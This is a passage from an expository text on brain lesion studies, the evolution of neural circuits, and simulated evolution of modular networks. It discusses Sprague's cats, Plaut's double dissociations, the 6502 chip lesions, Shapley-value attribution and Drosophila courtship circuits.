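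Brains can also compensate for damage. Another pathway may take over at once, or connections may change over the following days. Language models can also partly repair the effects of a removal, as a later section describes. If a patient still speaks months after a stroke, the brain can manage without the damaged area, but that area may have contributed a lot to speech before the stroke. Brief silencing, such as with the drug used on the prefrontal cortex in the vision experiments, leaves less time for slow changes, but it doesn't help with loops, which react within milliseconds.

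### A second lesion that restores sight

A second brain lesion can reverse some of the deficit caused by the first, which could not happen if damage had only local effects. Sprague (1966) showed this in cats in *Interaction of cortex and superior colliculus in mediation of visually guided behavior*. Removing the visual areas and much of the neighbouring cortex on one side of the brain left the cats blind to everything on the opposite side. Neurologists considered such blindness permanent and attributed it to the loss of visual cortex. But when Sprague also removed the superior colliculus from the other half of the brain, the cats began to respond to things on their blind side again.

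If the missing cortex is on the left, the cat is blind on the right. The left colliculus could still guide the cat towards things on its right, but Sprague concluded that the right colliculus was inhibiting the left one. Removing the right colliculus restored vision, and so did cutting the bundle of fibres that joins the two colliculi.

Wallace, Rosenquist and Sprague (1990), in *Ibotenic acid lesions of the lateral substantia nigra restore visual orientation behavior*, later found that the fibres that matter pass through this bundle but don't connect the two colliculi. Damage to part of the substantia nigra, another midbrain structure, also restored the cats' ability to turn towards things they saw. The recovery is only partial, according to *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect*. Jiang, Stanford and colleagues (2021), in *Association Cortex Is Essential to Reverse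 Hemianopia by Multisensory Training*, report that repeated exposure to lights paired with sounds can bring back vision on the blind side without a second lesion.

Experiments on mice have traced a similar imbalance to particular cells. In *A frontal transcallosal inhibition loop mediates interhemispheric balance in visuospatial processing*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) damaged the anterior cingulate area, near the front of the brain, on one side. The mice then failed to learn to detect changes on the opposite side of their visual field. In other mice, the researchers silenced only the neurons that connect this area to its partner in the other hemisphere. Those mice got worse at detecting changes on the opposite side and better on the same side. In the mice with damage, activating inhibitory cells in the intact hemisphere improved detection on the impaired side.

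In Sprague's cats, then, losing the cortex abolished an ability that another structure could still provide. Schneider found a clear double dissociation between the same two structures in hamsters. A double dissociation can show that two parts do different jobs without showing how strongly each affects the other.

### Double dissociations without matching modules

Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, reproduced the opposite difficulties of patients CAV and PW in an artificial network that had no separate modules for abstract and concrete words. The two patients' difficulties seem to show that the brain has such modules. The network learned to read 40 words. Signals passed from letter units through an intermediate layer to units that stood for features of meaning, such as being alive or being made of wood. These meaning units also formed a loop with "clean-up" units, which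 pulled an approximate meaning towards the nearest correct one.

Cutting connections from the letters to the intermediate layer mainly impaired abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the clean-up loop and relied less on the forward path.

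Bullinaria objects that this network does have two parts with different roles, and that the disagreement is mostly over whether to call them modules. The objection is fair, since the double dissociation correctly revealed a division within the network. But someone who had seen only the reading scores would have named the parts "abstract words" and "concrete words" instead of "forward path" and "clean-up loop". The example therefore counts more against the claim that parts match familiar functions than against the claim that researchers can study them one at a time.

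Plaut also found, more troublingly for neurologists, that random damage of the same size in the same place sometimes impaired abstract words more and sometimes concrete words more. Malharin and colleagues found the same in a simpler network, with no units between its letter units and meaning units. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and cut between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections at random, giving 100 simulated patients at each level of damage. When they cut connections from letters to meanings, most patients had more trouble with abstract words, but at every level some had more trouble with concrete ones. Cutting connections among the meaning units disproportionately impaired only concrete words.

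Neurologists often draw conclusions from one or two patients, and Bullinaria notes that the clearest dissociations become the best known. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that such cases may simply come from the two ends of a bell curve. Among enough patients with the same kind of damage, a few will show unusual patterns of impairment by chance.

But chance matters less in large networks. In a network with 30 intermediate units, Bullinaria found that a single connection often carried a signal larger than the total reaching an output unit, because signals from other connections cancelled most of it, so removing that connection could change the answer. This was rare with 100 units. As networks grew, the apparent double dissociations turned into single ones, and the words that a network had learned first and best were the last it lost. Brains have so many neurons that chance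 differences between lesions should mostly average out, although Bullinaria's simulations used networks without loops.

Some double dissociations persist in large networks. Bullinaria obtained one between common words with irregular spellings and rare words with regular ones, because frequency and regularity both protect a word from damage but to different degrees. A damaged network that reads all words by one route also loses irregular words such as "pint" first, as some patients do. Other patterns remain hard to produce in a single network. Bullinaria couldn't get a one-route network to behave like WB, a patient who read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones, so WB is better evidence for a separate route than the patients who lose irregular words. Chater concludes that researchers should judge each double dissociation on its merits, together with other evidence.

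### Every transistor in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording could look up how their microprocessor, the MOS 6502, worked, which nobody can do for a patient's brain. Enthusiasts had mapped its wiring by dissolving the casing in acid and photographing the silicon under a microscope. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the equivalent of an animal's behaviours.

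For each "lesion", they forced one transistor to stay on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game affected | 1,565 |
| One game stopped | 186 |
| Two games stopped | 200 |
| All three games stopped | 1,560 |

About 11 per cent of the lesions were selective. A neuroscientist would find these the most interesting, although no transistor is specific to one game. (The published counts add up to one more than the chip's 3,510 transistors.)

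Jonas and Kording then tried other standard methods from neuroscience:

| Method | Result on the chip | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several "cell types", some with real roles, such as storing a bit | All the transistors are physically of one type |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen | A few seem tuned to brightness | None of the five published examples controls brightness directly |
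| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that look like those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | A mixture of true and false links | The wiring shows which links are real |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals exist but explain little about how the chip computes |

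The fourth method, Granger causality, uses the same comparison Anthes and colleagues made between V4 and IT. On the chip, it correctly showed that the instruction decoder affects a set of status bits. But it missed the influence of the accumulator, a store of numbers, on the registers during Pitfall, and it indicated communication between two halves of the decoder that work independently. The links between V4 and IT could be misleading in the same way.

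The obvious objection is that brains differ from chips. Jonas and Kording accept that brains evolved, that neurons are far more complicated than transistors and receive many more inputs, and that brains have more redundancy. They reply that most of these differences should make the chip easier to study, since it has one kind of component, contains no randomness, and can be measured and changed in every part. This reply is persuasive for the recording methods but weaker for the lesions, because few single neurons in a mammal are as important as any of the 1,560 transistors whose loss stopped every game.

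Jonas and Kording also admit that they applied the methods naively. A good neuroscientist would choose a task that isolates one ability, whereas starting a game uses most of the chip at once. The lesions would have revealed much more if the experimenters had made the processor repeat a single operation, such as addition. Knowing that processors contain adders, they could also have searched for them. Jonas and Kording answer that brain researchers rarely have either advantage, since almost any behaviour involves attention, perception and movement together. But experiments on brains can come closer to isolating one ability than the video games did. In the face-patch experiment, for example, most of the task stayed the same while the monkeys' target changed.

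The processor example is a poor argument against splitting systems into parts, because the processor does divide cleanly into a decoder, an arithmetic unit and registers, and the methods failed to find this structure. When similar methods fail to find clear modules in a brain, the brain may have none, or it may have modules that the methods can't detect.

### A circuit in the stomach of crabs

The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons near the stomach of crabs and lobsters, shows how much researchers can learn from an almost complete wiring diagram of a circuit in a living animal. It produces a fast rhythm that pumps and filters food and a slower one that moves the teeth that grind it. Neuroscientists worked out the ganglion's connections decades ago, and it can keep producing the fast rhythm in a dish.

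Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell model of the circuit behind the fast rhythm, varying the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the cells. Many versions with very different settings produced almost identical rhythms. Two crabs whose stomachs move in the same way may therefore react differently to the same damage, and the average of their measurements may not describe a working circuit.

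The same wiring can also serve several functions. Eve Marder and others found that chemicals released in the ganglion change the strength of its synapses and how readily its cells fire. The same cells produce different rhythms depending on the mixture, and some neurons switch from the fast rhythm to the slow one. *Construction of a pattern-generating circuit with neurons of different networks* (Meyrand, Simmers and Moulins, 1991) describes a more drastic change in lobsters. When certain neurons that modulate the ganglion become active, cells from several circuits stop producing their usual rhythms and form a new circuit, which seems to control swallowing.

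A lesion can still reveal what a cell contributes to one of these rhythms, but the answer may not hold under a different mixture of chemicals or a week later. Cutting the nerve that brings the chemicals to the ganglion usually stops the fast rhythm, so they appear to be necessary. But in lobsters, Thoby-Brisson and Simmers (1998) found that the rhythm returned after some days without them.

### Damaging parts in combination

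Damaging one part at a time misses redundancy and can misjudge parts that oppose each other. One remedy is to damage the parts in every possible combination and divide the credit among them. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) did this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

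To calculate it, start with every part removed, restore the parts one at a time, and note how much each one changes the animal's performance. The change depends on which parts are already back, so the rule takes an average over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/N!) Σ_R [v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)]

Here φᵢ is the credit that part i receives, N is the number of parts, R is an order for restoring them, Pᵢ is the set of parts restored before i, and v is the performance with only the listed parts working. The credits always add up to the performance of the intact system.

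Suppose an animal has three parts. A guide turns it towards food with strength 6. A rival can block the guide, and a brake keeps the rival quiet. The animal turns with strength 6 when the guide works and the rival is either absent or braked, and with strength 0 otherwise.

| Part | Loss when removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Guide | 6 | 5 |
| Brake | 6 | 2 |
| Rival | 0 | −1 |

The three parts can be restored in six orders. The guide adds 6 in five of them and nothing in the sixth, where the rival is restored before it and the brake after it, so its credit is 30/6 = 5. The brake adds 6 in the two orders where it comes last, so its credit is 12/6 = 2. The rival subtracts 6 only when it is restored after the guide and before the brake, so its credit is −6/6 = −1.

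Judged by single lesions, the brake looks as important as the guide, and the rival looks irrelevant. The losses from these lesions add up to 12, twice the intact animal's performance. Removing the brake abolishes turning, and then removing the rival restores it, which is a small Sprague effect.

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) found almost the same arrangement in a network produced by simulated evolution to play Space Invaders. The network received 12 numbers describing the screen and chose among six actions. It scored 337 on average, against 148 for random play and about 1,650 for people. They first removed its neurons and connections one at a time. Removing one output neuron, labelled 0, had no effect on the score, but cutting that neuron's connection to itself did more harm than cutting any other connection.

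They then damaged parts in combination. Since N parts have 2ᴺ combinations, they sampled 1,000 random orders instead of testing every combination. Neuron 0 now ranked as the most influential neuron. Its connection to itself had a large positive value, and one of its inputs, which had seemed unimportant when damaged alone, had a negative value.

The network's activity explained these values. Neuron 0 stands for "do nothing". The input excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without that connection, the network outputs "do nothing" too often and the player freezes. Cutting the input to neuron 0 as well restores normal play, as does removing the neuron altogether.

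Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion disturbed the correlations between neurons. The lesions that disturbed them most also tended to reduce the score most, so both measures supported the ranking from single lesions, but neither matched the Shapley values. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) warn more generally, in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, that a unit's activity may not reveal how much it contributes.

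Shapley values also have limits. The rival's value of −1 doesn't match any experiment on the animal, since removing the rival either changes nothing or restores all 6 units of turning. Because the values are averages, they don't predict the effect of every lesion, as the full list of eight combinations does. Sharing credit is also partly a matter of convention. In the two-part loop with a gain of 0.9, the rule credits A with 5.5 of A's response and B with 4.5, although the response depends on a signal that needs both parts. Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge that the values show how much a part contributes but not what it computes, though in their network the values were useful for showing where to look.

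The main obstacle in brains is the number of possible combinations of parts, which is more than a billion for just thirty parts. Strokes are a natural source of combined lesions because they often damage several areas at once. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* applies the method to 150 brain areas plus a region for the rest of the brain. No group of patients could cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, so any such study has to estimate the others.

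Researchers can also fit a model to recordings and use it to predict the effects of lesions that nobody has made. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* tests this on simulated circuits with two areas, where the predictions can be checked against the true effects. In one circuit, silencing the second area reduced the rate of successful trials by only 3 percentage points. A standard recurrent network fitted to the circuit's activity predicted that every trial would succeed. Models with more biological detail came much closer.

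## How old circuits take on new functions in evolution

In a crab's stomach, the same neurons can produce different rhythms depending on the chemicals around them. Existing circuits also take on new functions over evolutionary time, through changes in their cells and connections. Each change had to work in an animal that already depended on the rest of its nervous system to survive.

### Tinkering and entrenchment

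In 1977 the biologist François Jacob compared evolution to a tinkerer, who makes things out of whatever is lying around. Unlike an engineer, a lineage of animals cannot start from a plan, order suitable materials, or scrap a design that has reached a dead end.

Cisek and Hayden (2022), in *Neuroscience needs evolution*, add that genes are more like a recipe than a plan of the finished brain. Later steps depend on earlier ones, so a change to an early step usually spoils what follows. Successful changes tend to add a step at the end of development, duplicate a system so that the copies can diverge, or drop a whole series of steps.

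William Wimsatt uses the term "generative entrenchment" to describe how a feature becomes harder to change as more comes to depend on it. Suppose that each step that depends on a feature has a 90 per cent chance of still working after the feature changes, and that the animal needs every step to work. With n steps, the animal's chance of surviving the change is 0.9ⁿ, which is 90 per cent for one step, 35 per cent for ten and less than 0.003 per cent for a hundred.

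In the vertebrate eye, a well-known case, the light-sensitive cells face away from the lens, behind several layers of other cells. In distant ancestors these cells faced outwards on a flat sheet of tissue, but they turned inwards when the sheet folded into a tube. This did no harm, because the animals were almost transparent and used light only to keep daily rhythms and escape passing shadows. By the time eyes could form images, turning the cells round would have wrecked the rest of the eye's development. Octopuses and squid, whose nervous systems don't fold in this way, have cells that face the lens. Biologists have suggested functions for the vertebrate arrangement, such as filtering light, but Cisek and Hayden think it has none. Someone who tries to explain every feature of a nervous system by its function may therefore be looking for functions that some features don't have.

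Neural circuits can also come to depend on each other as they evolve. If a circuit has always received a signal from its neighbour, a mutation that makes it rely on that signal does no harm at the time. Many generations later, cutting the connection may disable a function that once worked without it.

### Neural reuse and neuronal recycling

The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson argues that new abilities mostly use existing circuits, which keep their old functions. He calls this neural reuse. Brain tissue consumes a lot of energy, so sharing a circuit takes less energy than growing another.

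The clearest examples come from small nervous systems, and *Allocating structure to function* (Anderson and Finlay, 2014) collects several. In a pond snail, one of the three neurons that generate the breathing rhythm is also needed for learning, and removing its cell body can prevent long-term memories from forming. In well-fed worms, avoiding a certain repellent smell depends almost entirely on one type of sensory neuron. After an hour without food, it also depends on two other types.

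Anderson's theory predicts that older areas of the human brain take part in more tasks, because they have had longer to acquire new uses. It also predicts that recent abilities such as language draw on more widely scattered areas than vision does, because more circuits were available for reuse by the time these abilities appeared. Surveys of large collections of imaging experiments fit both predictions.

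That evidence is weaker than it seems. The "older" areas in these surveys are the sensory areas. Almost every experiment involves seeing or hearing something, so these areas would be active in many tasks whatever their evolutionary history. Also, an area that seems to serve many tasks may contain several specialised patches, as Fedorenko and colleagues found within Broca's area.

In Poldrack's database, comparisons that involved language were more likely to show activation in Broca's area than those that didn't. Anderson and Finlay also cite his finding that tasks without language activated the area more times in total than language tasks did. That total was higher because the database held far more comparisons without language.

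Stanislas Dehaene's theory of neuronal recycling holds that skills too recent to have evolved, such as reading and mathematics, must take over a piece of cortex that already does something suitable and is flexible enough to change. *From Action to Cognition* (Ptak, Doganci and Bourgeois, 2021) describes one line of evidence. Faces activate the lower temporal lobe about equally on both sides in people who can't read, but more strongly on the right in readers. Tests of people with different levels of literacy suggest that reading gradually displaces face responses on the left.

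Reading is only a few thousand years old, too recent for dedicated circuits to have evolved, so it must rely on older ones. But this neuronal recycling happens within one lifetime, so it is evidence that cortex can take on new functions, not evidence of how evolution arranged the rest of the brain. The new skill also competes with the old one for cortical space, whereas Anderson expects one circuit to serve both.

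Anderson concludes that researchers should stop trying to divide the brain into separable parts. Ptak and colleagues disagree, arguing that a brain network can be fairly isolated at one moment and open to influence at another, and that if damage to an area impairs an ability, the ability must depend on that area in some way. For comparison, every program reuses a processor's adder, which is still a good module because it does the same small job each time. Reuse of this kind makes it a mistake to name parts after tasks, but researchers can still study the parts one at a time. The worm's sensory neurons are harder to study this way because their contribution changes with hunger.

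### Why brain regions seldom evolve alone

Anderson and Finlay argue that species with unusual skills rarely have unusually large versions of the brain regions that support those skills, which suggests that selection cannot easily enlarge one region at a time. Across vertebrates, most variation in the size of brain regions follows the size of the whole brain. This is partly because vertebrates share a timetable of development, in which the regions whose neurons form latest grow disproportionately in large brains.

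A survey of ten hearing-related structures in 53 mammals found that the structures' volumes rose and fell together and that brain size predicted them. The species whose hearing structures most exceeded the predicted size were the little brown bat, the beaver and the laboratory mouse. Other small echolocating bats were not unusual, and beavers are not considered hearing specialists. Similarly, whole-brain size predicts a mammal's dexterity better than the relative size of its touch cortex does.

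Striking exceptions are easy to find when comparing only two species. The typical error in predicting a region's size is 0.187 natural log units. In a moderate sample, the errors span about five times that amount, so a region may differ by a factor of e⁰·⁹³⁵, or about 2.5, between species whose brains are otherwise much alike. The superior colliculus differs tenfold in volume between laboratory rats, which are active at night, and ground squirrels, which are active by day. But studies across many rodents have found no significant link between midbrain size and the time of day when the animals are active.

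Growth in one part may also have little effect on behaviour, because development compensates. When experimenters gave the superior colliculus far more input from the eye than normal, each neuron still responded to a normal-sized patch of the visual field. The ratio of two kinds of colour-sensitive cell in the eye varies 25-fold between people, yet people agree almost perfectly on which light is pure yellow. Brains therefore tolerate some changes much better than the calculation about entrenchment suggests.

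Anderson and Finlay acknowledge exceptions. The brain areas that songbirds use for singing vary between species with singing ability, and the limbic system, which includes areas for smell and memory, has varied fairly independently of the rest of the brain for some 450 million years. They also accept that a large region such as the cerebellum must contain many functional parts, and that its total volume could hide their specialisations. The size data are good evidence against the idea that selection routinely enlarges one region for one skill, but they reveal much less about small circuits, which can change their connections without any change in size.

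### The triune brain

The best-known attempt to divide the brain by its evolutionary history is the neuroscientist Paul MacLean's "triune brain." He described three formations, inherited from reptiles, early mammals and later mammals. In his account, the reptilian formation controls movement and basic bodily functions, the limbic system produces emotion, and the neocortex, the layered outer sheet of a mammal's brain, handles reasoning. In the popular version, evolution added new layers on top of the old ones and left the old ones unchanged. Jacob similarly likened the human neocortex to a jet engine attached to an old horse cart.

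MacLean's own view was less crude. *Neural and Mental Hierarchies* points out that he saw the three brains as interconnected computers that cooperate. But he also thought each had its own intelligence and memory, which implies that researchers could study them almost separately.

Comparative anatomy contradicts the idea that evolution stacked new brain regions on top of old ones. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (Steffen, Hedges and Matheson, 2022) explains that all vertebrates share the same basic brain regions in different proportions, just as an elephant's trunk is an altered snout, not an added organ. Even lampreys, jawless fish whose ancestors separated from ours about 520 million years ago, have a pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the neocortex in mammals. The lamprey pallium contains maps of the visual field and the body, and an area that produces movements when stimulated.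 *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (Cisek, 2019) says the common ancestor of lampreys and mammals probably had this circuit, but that the two groups could have evolved it separately.

The supposedly old parts of the brain have changed too. *Molecular diversity and evolution of neuron types in the amniote brain* (2022) compared the neurons of mice and bearded dragons, a type of lizard, and found both shared and divergent types within the same broad classes. According to the Max Planck Society's *Dragons and brain evolution*, reptiles and mammals each evolved their own neuron types from a common ancestral set. The human brainstem, which MacLean assigned to the reptilian brain, has clusters of neurons that anatomists haven't seen in other species, as *Comparative analysis of four nuclei in the human brainstem* reports.

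The layers don't have separate jobs either. The hippocampus belongs to the limbic system but is better known for its role in memory, and emotional responses also involve the cortex and the brainstem. *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* notes that neurobiologists rejected the layered account long ago, although introductory psychology textbooks still teach it.

### Cisek's phylogenetic refinement

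Cisek also uses evolution to divide up the brain, but he starts from the sequence of changes that biologists can reconstruct. His method, phylogenetic refinement, begins with a simple ancestral system for controlling behaviour and treats every later mechanism as a modification of an earlier one, so the theory's categories split in the same order as the circuits did.

His basic unit is a loop that runs through the outside world. A condition such as hunger or a passing shadow triggers an action that tends to remove the condition. A researcher who traces only the path from senses to muscles misses half of the loop and the purpose of the action.

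One example is the way vertebrates approach food and escape from threats. Their distant ancestors probably resembled the amphioxus, a small worm-like sea animal with a single patch of light-sensitive cells at the front. When a shadow fell on the patch, a group of neurons made the animal swim until the shadow was gone. Those neurons became the tectum, which is called the superior colliculus in mammals.

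Later the patch split into two eyes, each connected mainly to the opposite side of the tectum. A shadow on the left then activated the right side of the tectum, which made the animal turn right, away from the danger. In early vertebrates, the part of the tectum that receives signals from the space in front of the animal also gained connections to the opposite side of the body. These connections made the animal turn towards an object instead of away from it.

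The escape and approach circuits have to handle multiple targets differently. An animal with two threats nearby can safely swim in the average of the two escape directions, but if it swims in the average direction of two pieces of food, it misses both. Approach therefore needs a winner-take-all circuit like the one Bowman and Su simulated, and the lamprey's tectum contains lateral inhibition that could provide it. The choice between approach and escape also happens in the tectum. Small objects excite the approach cells, which respond easily, while large looming objects excite the escape cells, which need a stronger signal.

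Cisek divides this behaviour into an approach loop and an escape loop, each with its own sensing, selection and movement, so damage to one could spare the other. A conventional account would divide it into perceiving the object, deciding what to do and moving, so damage to perception should impair both approach and escape. Experiments on rodents support Cisek's division. Stimulating the part of the superior colliculus that receives signals from the space overhead, where predators often appear, makes the animal defend itself or flee, while stimulating the part that deals with the space below, where food lies, makes it approach.

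On this view, the brain has no single decision-making system. The choices of whether to sleep or wake, whether to approach or escape, and which fruit to grasp depend on mechanisms that evolved at different times in different circuits.

Cisek quotes an objection from Francis Crick, who thought that biologists should find out how a mechanism works before worrying about its evolution. A circuit's present function may have little to do with its origin. For example, artificial networks that only label photographs predict activity in inferotemporal (IT) cortex fairly well, even though Cisek treats object recognition as a specialised form of action selection. Cisek calls his scheme a sketch and expects corrections. He also leaves open whether humans evolved a separate system for cognition on top of the older loops, though he doubts that a few million years was long enough.

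His account challenges feed-forward explanations and everyday names for parts, but it is much less of a problem for studying parts one at a time, since approach and escape look like fairly separate loops.

### Courtship circuits in fruit flies

Studies of fruit fly courtship provide the best evidence that evolution can alter one part of a circuit and leave the others working. A male fly tastes the chemicals on a female's body by tapping her with his forelegs. In his brain, a cluster of neurons called P1 combines signals about a possible mate and triggers persistent courtship.

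Coleman, Morantte and colleagues (2024), in *A modular circuit coordinates the diversification of courtship strategies*, compared this circuit in several species of *Drosophila*. P1 has the same role in all four species in which researchers have activated it, but males respond very differently to 7-tricosene, a chemical that both sexes of *D. simulans* and *D. yakuba* carry:

| Species | Effect of 7-tricosene on males | P1's response to the taste of females of the same species | Courtship in the dark |
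|---|---|---|---|
| *D. melanogaster* | Discourages courtship | Strong | Sustained |
| *D. simulans* | Little or none | Weak | Brief |
| *D. yakuba* | Encourages courtship | Strong | Sustained |

(Females of *D. melanogaster* carry a different chemical, which excites their own males.)

In *D. yakuba*, the change involves both the legs and the brain. The taste neurons on the legs of *D. melanogaster* come in pairs. One neuron detects the *D. melanogaster* female's chemical and promotes courtship, while the other detects the chemicals of other species, including 7-tricosene, and suppresses it. In *D. yakuba*, the two neurons seem to have swapped sensitivities, so 7-tricosene activates the neuron that promotes courtship.

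P1, in the brain, contains some neurons that express the gene *fruitless* and some that don't. Coleman and colleagues labelled one group of only *fruitless* neurons and another that included both kinds. Only the mixed group responded to 7-tricosene in *D. yakuba*, which suggests that the response came from the neurons without *fruitless*. Activating either group was enough to make males pursue females of another species and sing to them. Silencing the mixed group weakened courtship in the dark, but silencing the *fruitless* group had little effect.

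P1 neurons therefore share an output but differ in their inputs. A new signal can become linked to courtship through one subtype while older signals, such as the sight of a moving fly, continue to work. *D. yakuba* males lacking a receptor needed to taste these chemicals couldn't sustain courtship in the dark but still pursued females vigorously in the light.

Coleman and colleagues don't know what changed in the connections between the legs and P1, and they can't rule out that the *fruitless* neurons act as a backup. The subtypes are also only partly separate modules, since both trigger the same behaviour. Still, the silencing experiments test what the neurons do, something comparisons of brain size can't do.

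Courtship song has changed in a similar way. Brand and Coleman (2025) report in their review, *From neurons to novelty*, that the same type of command neuron produces different songs in *D. melanogaster* and *D. yakuba*. *D. melanogaster* males sing both pulses and a hum called sine song. *D. yakuba* has kept the pulse song but lost the sine song, along with most or all of the neurons that organise it, largely because those cells die.

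But the circuits for the two songs overlap. *Activity of nested neural circuits drives different courtship songs in Drosophila* reports that in *D. melanogaster*, nerve cord neurons active during sine song are also active during pulse song, along with additional neurons. Either pulse song never depended on the cells that *D. yakuba* lost, or the rest of the circuit adjusted to their absence.

### Why evolvability can favour modules

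Evolvability is a population's capacity to produce useful heritable changes. Suppose a mutation has a 10 per cent chance of improving one behaviour. If it also affects four others that already work well, and has a 50 per cent chance of harming each, the chance of an improvement without damage falls to 0.1 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.6 per cent. When behaviours have separate circuits, a mutation can improve one without affecting the others, which is why Simon expected nearly decomposable organisms to gain fitness faster.

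Separate circuits can evolve through duplication. If development produces two copies of a group of neurons, one can change while the other keeps its original function, as often happens with duplicated genes. Brand and Coleman mention a proposal that the songbird's pathway for learning songs arose this way, but say that the role of duplication in mating circuits is still a hypothesis. Modules could also form when development divides a uniform group of neurons into subtypes.

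Selection can't favour a modular brain just because it will be useful to an animal's descendants. The modules must bring an immediate benefit, arise as a by-product, or persist because lineages that have them adapt and survive more often. Simulated evolution can test such explanations.

A circuit that evolves easily may still be hard to understand by removing its parts. Spare copies are useful to evolution, but their redundancy can hide what each one does. Some circuits may have no visible function. *D. santomea* females spread their wings to accept a mate. *D. melanogaster* females never do this naturally, but activating the matching neurons makes them do it. Silencing those neurons could not have revealed this ability, because the females don't naturally spread their wings.

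The fly results are compatible with those on brain scaling, because P1 subtypes are so small that changes to them needn't affect the size of any region Anderson and Finlay discuss. Courtship may also be unusually favourable to modules, since it differs greatly even between close relatives, and birdsong, one of the main exceptions to coordinated scaling, is often part of courtship. Brand and Coleman warn that most of the circuit-level evidence comes from work centred on *D. melanogaster*. It would be risky to assume that the circuits for memory or planning in mammals are equally separable.

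### What comparison between species can establish

Comparing species is most reliable for working out when a feature arose. According to *Cortical interneurons*, a feature shared by reptiles, birds and mammals probably existed before these groups separated, while one found only in mammals probably arose in mammals. Turtles, lizards and songbirds have inhibitory neurons much like those of mice, so their common ancestor probably had them too.

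This reasoning fails when similar features evolve more than once, because two species may then have very similar parts that they did not inherit from a common ancestor. Birds and mammals separately evolved larger brains with more neurons, according to *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, and their circuits may have converged too. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (2025) found that the pallia of chicks, geckos and mice contain sensory circuits with equivalent structures and functions, but that the neurons in these circuits form at different times and in different regions of the developing brain. Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025) says that this result challenges the assumption of a common origin.

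Cisek thinks that biologists can infer how a lineage changed but may never know exactly why. For example, one popular hypothesis is that humans evolved larger brains to handle social life. Anderson and Finlay note that its supporters have not settled whether the whole cortex, particular regions or a distinctive type of large neuron is what matters.

In the relay between the eyes and the cortex, primates active by day have a higher proportion of cells for fine detail than nocturnal primates do. One researcher explained this as an adaptation for finding fruit. Finlay and colleagues confirmed the pattern in more species but traced it to a likely cause in development. Cells for the edge of the visual field compete with cells for the centre for space in the cortex, and many of the edge cells lose this competition and die. If that is right, the ratio changed without any selection for extra cells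 to detect fruit.

Researchers can test evolutionary explanations more directly in flies because they can silence or activate matching neurons in closely related species, which is impossible in the extinct ancestors of humans. If silencing P1 neurons had left *D. yakuba* males courting normally in the dark, that result would have been strong evidence against the proposed explanation.

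## When simulated evolution produces modules

Researchers can evolve small artificial networks in a computer for thousands of generations, changing one condition at a time to see how it affects modularity. Nobody can rerun the evolution of a fly this way, with neurons that need less energy or a steadier environment, to learn whether its courtship circuits would still separate.

### Breeding networks

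A simulation usually starts with a population of randomly connected networks. A program gives each network the same task and scores its answers. Networks with higher scores leave more copies, and each copy may carry random mutations, such as a new connection, a lost connection or a changed weight. This cycle repeats for a set number of generations.

Researchers usually measure how modular an evolved network is with Q, the share of connections that fall inside groups minus the share expected there by chance. Suppose units A, B and C all connect to each other, as do D, E and F, and a single connection joins C to D. Six of the seven connections, or 86 per cent, lie inside a triangle. Each triangle has half of all the connection ends, so by chance a quarter of connections would fall inside each triangle, or half in total. Q is therefore 0.86 − 0.5 = 0.36. Two more connections between the triangles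 would reduce it to 6/9 − 0.5, or 0.17. Most networks can be divided in many ways, and researchers report the division with the highest Q.

### Goals that share sub-goals

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005) found that modules can evolve when the goal keeps changing but its parts stay the same. One of their tasks uses a "retina" of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side count as objects. The goal switches between reporting whether both sides contain an object and reporting whether at least one side does. Both goals share the sub-goals of recognising objects on the left and recognising objects on the right.

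Networks that evolved under a fixed goal were not modular and adapted slowly to a new goal, while those that evolved under a goal that kept switching were modular and adapted quickly. A network that recognises left and right objects separately only has to change how it combines the two answers, so its descendants recover first after each switch. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

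Other simulations suggest that changing goals alone do not always produce modules. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes gene networks in hosts whose targets kept changing as their parasites evolved. Modularity didn't increase under any settings, even when only half of the relevant genes took part in the coevolution. By contrast, *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* reports that modularity rose in gene networks that had to produce a second pattern of activity while keeping the first. The increase was larger when the networks had few connections.

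The type of mutation also affects whether modules evolve. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) found that the usual rule, which adds a random number to a connection's strength, rarely leads to modules or sparse networks. One likely reason is that adding a random number to a strength of zero almost never leaves it at zero, so these mutations keep creating weak connections the network doesn't need.

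It is also unclear how many natural environments change in the required way, or often enough. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) raises this doubt and proposes a cause of modularity that works even when the environment stays the same.

### A cost for connections

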